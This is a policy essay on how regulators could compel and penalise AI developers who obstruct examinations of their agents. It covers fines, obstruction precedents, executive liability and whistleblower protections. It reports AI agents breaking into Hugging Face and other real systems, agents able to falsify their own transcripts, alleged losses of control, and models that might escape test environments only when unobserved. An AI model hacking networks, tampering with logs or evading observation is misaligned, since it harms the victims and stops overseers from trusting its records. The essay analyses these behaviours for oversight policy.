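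The law could also require cloud hosts to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it does not appear to have finalized it. Verification would help most with agents on rented servers, though a determined customer could use a stolen identity or a host in another country, and it would not help with agents on hijacked machines. It would also have made little difference in July, when the operator was a well-known company that had lost track of what its agents were doing.

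Developers could instead try to prevent the offence by building agents to obey the law, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The proposal's central idea is that an agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains. *Law-Following AI* calls its proposal only a first step, and no developer has shown that it can make an agent obey the law reliably.

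An agent that did so would not have broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the July test, and might well have weakened this safeguard too. An agent can also break the law while trying to follow it, if it is wrong about the facts. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

Arbel and colleagues think human accountability will not be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, with human owners and AI managers. It would hold money and computing power, and the law would recognise its actions only if they bore its digital certificate. Every certified action would be traceable to the owners. The AI managers would have reason to guard the certificate and obey the law, since fines and damages would use up resources they needed for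 their own goals.

An examiner could subpoena an A-corp, and if courts treated the A-corp like other corporations, it could not invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. No country appears to have created an A-corp, and Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, requires directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Even under a legal mandate, an agent that broke into a network without using a certificate would be as hard to trace as before.

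## Penalties for obstruction

Courts can punish a developer, unlike an AI agent, for defying an examiner, but whether it obeys still depends on what it has to hide. A rational company complies if the expected penalty, plus the business it would lose by refusing, exceeds the cost of what disclosure would reveal. In symbols:

pF + B > D

Whether a fine deters a developer from obstructing an examination depends on its size, the chance of having to pay it, the business the developer would lose by obstructing, and the cost of disclosure, which could include lawsuits, a delayed release and leaked trade secrets. If disclosure would cost little, a modest fine is enough. The fine has to be large for a developer with very damaging records, and an examiner usually can't tell in advance which developers have such records.

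A company that openly refuses can expect the regulator to notice, but one that hides a file may get away with it. If the regulator finds out, the company usually pays both for hiding the file and for what was in it. Leaving lost business aside, disclosing the file is then cheaper only if p(F + D) > D, where p is the chance of discovery, F is the fine for hiding the file, and D is what its contents would cost the company. The fine must therefore exceed D(1 − p)/p. If D is $500 million, the fine must exceed $500 million when the chance of discovery is one in two, and $2 billion when it is one in five.

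### Fines in AI laws

| Law | Penalty | Conduct it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models, refusing or misleading the Commission, withholding a model | In force |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | Refusing to provide information or weights, or releasing a system without complying | US Senate bill |
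| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Breaking most duties on reporting, audits and verification | US House bill |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Defying an order to suspend or restrict a model | US House bill |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Up to $2,500 per violation | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | In force |

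The AI Act caps fines for obstruction at 3% of turnover, the same ceiling as for breaking its other rules. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, negligence is enough for a fine, so a developer could be fined for handing over transcripts that its agents had falsified if it should have protected the transcripts better. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a separate, lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

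A developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion could owe at most $1.8 billion under the AI Act, treating a euro as worth a dollar. The US Senate bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would take 1,800 days, or almost five years, to reach that amount. The developer takes in about $164 million a day, so it would cover each day's fine in about nine minutes. Even $1.8 billion is less than the $2 billion penalty needed to deter it from hiding the $500 million file if the chance of being caught is one in five.

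The Senate bill's ban on release would cost this developer much more than the fine. If half its sales were American and the ban covered all its models, it would lose about $82 million in sales each day. The drug inspectors' refusal rule and the threat to delist Chinese companies were also effective because companies risked losing business.

Sales bans and turnover-based fines have little effect on a developer with no products or revenue. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, worth $32 billion, in discussing companies that have plenty of capital but no revenue. If the AI Act applied to such a company at all, the maximum fine would be €15 million, about 0.05% of Safe Superintelligence's value. A fine of $1 million a day would exceed that in less than three weeks.

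Daily fines also give a company a continuing reason to comply, whereas one that has paid a single fine may have little reason left. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", the EU's term for fines that accumulate, but it only empowers the Commission to impose ordinary fines. The Commission can take the length of a refusal into account, and it could presumably send a new request and fine the developer again. But before each fine, it would have to issue preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to reply.

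Under the larger fine in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), one continuing violation would cost at most $1.35 billion unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed the emergency order, because a preliminary order lasts at most 45 days and a full one 90. If renewal allowed the fine to run for 180 days, it would reach $1.8 billion. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

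The same bill is weak on ordinary obstruction. Its verification section lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine, but omits the duties to keep assessment records for five years and to show officials the unredacted report on request. The list does include a subsection that only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, so the drafters may have cited the wrong subsection. The US Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

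California's penalty looks small beside the others, and it punishes unfair conduct rather than the withholding of documents. If a court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted as one violation, the total would be a little over $200,000. But Smalley notes that the state wants the penalty for each violation from each defendant, and courts can count violations in ways that produce very large totals. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. California could try to count each misleading assurance that reached a customer as a violation.

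### European fines for broken seals and misleading answers

The European Commission has much more experience of fining obstruction in competition cases. In May 2006, its inspectors could not finish searching the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON Energie in one day, so they locked the selected documents in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. The next morning, the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone removes it. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million. In *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine, holding that E.ON could not avoid it by suggesting, without evidence, that the seal might have been defective.

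That reasoning would suit tamper-evident logs. If a log showed signs of alteration, the developer would have to offer evidence of a fault, and a regulator would not have to prove who made the change or what it concealed.

Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the fine was meant to be large enough that companies would not benefit from breaking a seal. This is close to the compliance condition, but the fine may not have been large enough to meet it. E.ON paid 0.14% of its turnover for breaking the seal, and the maximum was 1%. If the Commission had proved anticompetitive practices, it could have fined the company up to 10%. A company with proof of a serious cartel in the sealed room might therefore have faced a smaller fine by destroying it. The AI Act largely avoids this problem in its maximum fines, because a developer risks 3% for either obstruction or the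 underlying violation.

Facebook's case shows that the fine for a misleading answer can be small compared with the transaction under review. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which it wanted to buy. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook's staff had known. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) says the fine would have been higher if Facebook had not acknowledged the breach. Facebook kept WhatsApp because the Commission had approved the purchase after also considering the possibility that the accounts could be matched. According to LexBlog, the purchase cost $19 billion, so the fine added well under 1% to the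 price.

The European Commission's fines for obstruction are much larger than they used to be. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Mission impossible?* lists fines of €35,000 for Deutsche BP in 2002 and €90,000 for Tetra Laval in 2004. It also describes a 2000 case in which Mitsubishi paid €50,000 for failing to provide information and another €900,000 for delay. The Commission has since fined General Electric €52 million and Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million over misleading information in merger reviews. Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025) reports that the Commission did not fine a company for an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation until 2025. The sports-surface maker Eurofield and its former parent were fined about €172,000, after a 30% reduction for cooperation.

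The fines can also come late. In October 2026 the Commission fined the building-materials company Kingspan €40 million for misleading it during a merger review in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). If a company can earn 15% a year on its money, a fine paid after five years costs it about half as much as the same fine paid today. Delay benefits a fast-growing AI developer less, because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on recent turnover.

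Inspectors have sometimes caught obstruction as it happened. When the European Commission searched fragrance companies in March 2023, it asked to see the phones of some employees of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). Inspectors noticed that, after the inspection began, a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, according to the Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*. In November 2026 the Commission fined leading fragrance producers a total of €471.9 million for running a cartel (EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026)), so deleted messages had not prevented it from proving a case in the industry.

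LexBlog also describes a Czech energy company that paid €2.5 million partly because it failed to block employees' email accounts during an inspection. An AI developer could commit a similar breach by leaving its agents able to edit their transcripts after an examiner had asked for the transcripts to be frozen.

All these cases involve obstruction that the Commission discovered, so they provide little evidence of how often obstruction goes undetected. Political pressure could further reduce the chance of a fine for an American AI developer. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

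### Missing messages and destroyed records

Regulators imposed large fines on American financial firms for unrecorded messages on personal phones, without having to prove what the messages contained. In December 2021 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the bank's companies agreed to pay $75 million to the derivatives regulator. In September 2022 the two agencies announced about $1.8 billion in penalties against a group of large financial firms. Some of the supervisors who should have stopped their staff from using the forbidden channels were using them too.

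A similar rule for AI would let a regulator fine a developer for failing to keep required transcripts without showing that an agent had done something dangerous. Penalties would be more likely, because an inspector can more easily spot a gap in a log than reconstruct the missing entries. The rule would have to specify which records the developer must keep.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under Section 1517 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who corruptly obstructs a federal agency's examination of a financial institution faces up to five years in prison. In 1999, bank examiners found that hundreds of millions of dollars in loans were missing from the books of the First National Bank of Keystone in West Virginia. Two bank executives had truckloads of records buried on a ranch, and a jury convicted them of obstructing the examination. Section 1517 has no equivalent for examinations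 of AI developers.

Section 1519 is broader and carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if the agency has not opened an investigation. Thomas Trauger, a partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, altered working papers from an audit of the failed credit-card company NextCard to make the audit look more careful. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to about a year.

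Model weights would probably qualify as a record under section 1519. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a fisherman's conviction under that section for throwing undersized fish overboard, and the lead opinion limited the term "tangible object" to things that record or preserve information. A hard drive holding model weights would fit that description. But section 1519 does not punish a developer for openly refusing to hand over the drive, and it does not cover a purely state investigation like Alabama's.

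The intent requirement leaves a bigger gap. If an agent falsifies its own transcript, perhaps no person at the company has knowingly falsified anything. An employee who gives the transcript to federal investigators as genuine could be guilty of a crime if they know it was falsified, but probably not if they never checked.

Criminal charges against a company can do more damage than the court intends. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction after its staff shredded documents about Enron. The firm gave up its right to audit public companies and largely collapsed, and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not properly told the jury that the firm's staff had to know they were doing wrong. Prosecutors might hesitate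 to bring a similar case against an AI developer that hospitals or the armed forces relied on.

### Personal liability for executives

An executive can have reasons to hide something, such as a bonus or a promotion, even when honesty would cost the company less. The threat of prison affects the executive directly, since the company cannot serve the sentence for them.

The closest precedent in the technology industry is the prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber, hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them falsely state in signed agreements that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An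 executive at an AI company who hid a break-in by the company's AI agents from federal investigators would risk similar charges.

Food and drug law goes further because prosecutors do not always have to prove intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the FDA had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had delegated the cleaning to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. It recognised, however, that an executive who was powerless to do either could raise that as a defence. Park's fine was only $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives under the same doctrine. Refusing to admit an inspector violates the same statute, so prosecutors could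 try to use the doctrine there too.

A version of this rule for AI could cover cases where an agent falsifies a transcript without anyone's knowledge. The responsible executive would be liable for failing to build a system that agents couldn't tamper with. This liability seems harsh when nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably, and a prosecutor would have to decide how much prevention was possible. It could also make safety jobs harder to fill.

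The FRONTIER Act takes the narrower approach. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An executive who failed to ask what the engineers were doing would probably not be punished. For demands for information, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 falls between the two approaches. The regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer. If the company then commits an offence by refusing or lying, the manager can go to prison for up to two years for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

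### Adverse inference

An authority can assume that withheld evidence was unfavourable instead of punishing the refusal to provide it. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In American civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell a jury that it may or must assume this about lost electronic records, if the judge finds that the party responsible intended to deprive its opponent of them. In *Epic Games v. Google*, Google let many employees' chats delete automatically during the lawsuit. The judge told the jurors that they could infer the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 they found against the company.

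The intent requirement would protect a developer that lost evidence through carelessness. If, as OpenAI says, a repair wiped the agents' first message board, that alone would not justify telling a jury to assume the lost messages were unfavorable to the company.

Trade officials use adverse inferences against foreign companies they cannot easily compel to answer. When the US Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign manufacturer is selling goods at unfairly low prices, it asks the manufacturer for its prices and costs. If the manufacturer does not cooperate to the best of its ability, the department can choose unfavourable figures from the other available evidence and use them to calculate a higher import duty. It can do this without entering the factory or obtaining a foreign court's help.

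An AI regulator could similarly presume that a withheld model had failed its safety tests. The developer would then have to keep the model off the market or use the strictest safeguards. This would give any developer with better results a reason to disclose them, and its competitors' disclosures would make its silence more suspicious. The presumption works only if the regulator can check the results, since a developer could otherwise invent good ones. It also matters only when it can affect a decision, such as whether to grant a licence or how to decide a lawsuit. It would not give engineers a missing log they needed to fix the problem.

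EU rules on secrecy claims under the AI Act let the European Commission ask a company to justify each claim that a document contains business secrets. If the company does not answer in time, the Commission may treat the document as containing none.

### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

Harsh penalties could make a developer less willing to look for problems. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting only when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The 72 hours might never start for a developer that never searched its logs. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing its old test runs, and its lawyers might have been less supportive of the review if each discovery had put the company at risk of a large fine.

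*Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a related problem with reports of models escaping from test environments. A regulator that counted these reports would see progress if a developer trained its models not to escape, but also if it accidentally trained them to escape only when nobody is watching.

Nobody appears to have measured whether penalties discourage AI developers from testing their models. The best evidence from elsewhere is encouraging, though it concerns a different kind of company. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if it offered immunity for what they reported.

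The agency's leniency is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it meets stated conditions. Under the agency's current policy, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and, generally, before the government or someone else would have found it anyway. The policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm. Under similar terms, Anthropic would have had a good claim to leniency, because the two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's claim would have been weaker, because Hugging Face had already detected the July attack and reported it to the police.

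Financial regulators have also rewarded honest reports about missing records. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the investment bank Qatalyst Partners had failed to keep employees' messages, but it imposed no penalty because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. In aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The system excludes crimes and deliberate violations.

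An AI safe harbour should also exclude deliberate concealment and require developers to preserve the original logs and let examiners check them. Otherwise a company could confess to a minor incident and destroy the evidence of a worse one. The safe harbour should reduce government fines without blocking lawsuits by victims. The only similar protection in the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules is narrower. It covers reasonable, good-faith statements in a developer's public report on a model.

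The other weakness in the compliance condition is the low chance that a regulator will discover concealment. Whistleblowers raise that chance. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on catastrophic risks. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a court can block retaliation on a showing of reasonable cause, and its order stays in force during an appeal. But the law mainly protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company. The three employees OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared information with outside evaluators, who are not among those recipients. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

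*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act has no protection for whistleblowers, although an earlier draft of the broader bill did. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so might lose their job. The post also says the bill gives officials no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents when they receive a report. Without employees willing to talk, officials might have trouble discovering that a report was false.

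Congress could also offer whistleblowers money. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. Ten percent of a $1.8 billion fine would be $180 million, enough to make up for a lost career at most AI companies. A reward that large could tempt an employee to wait while a problem grew, so the law should reduce it for anyone who delays reporting.
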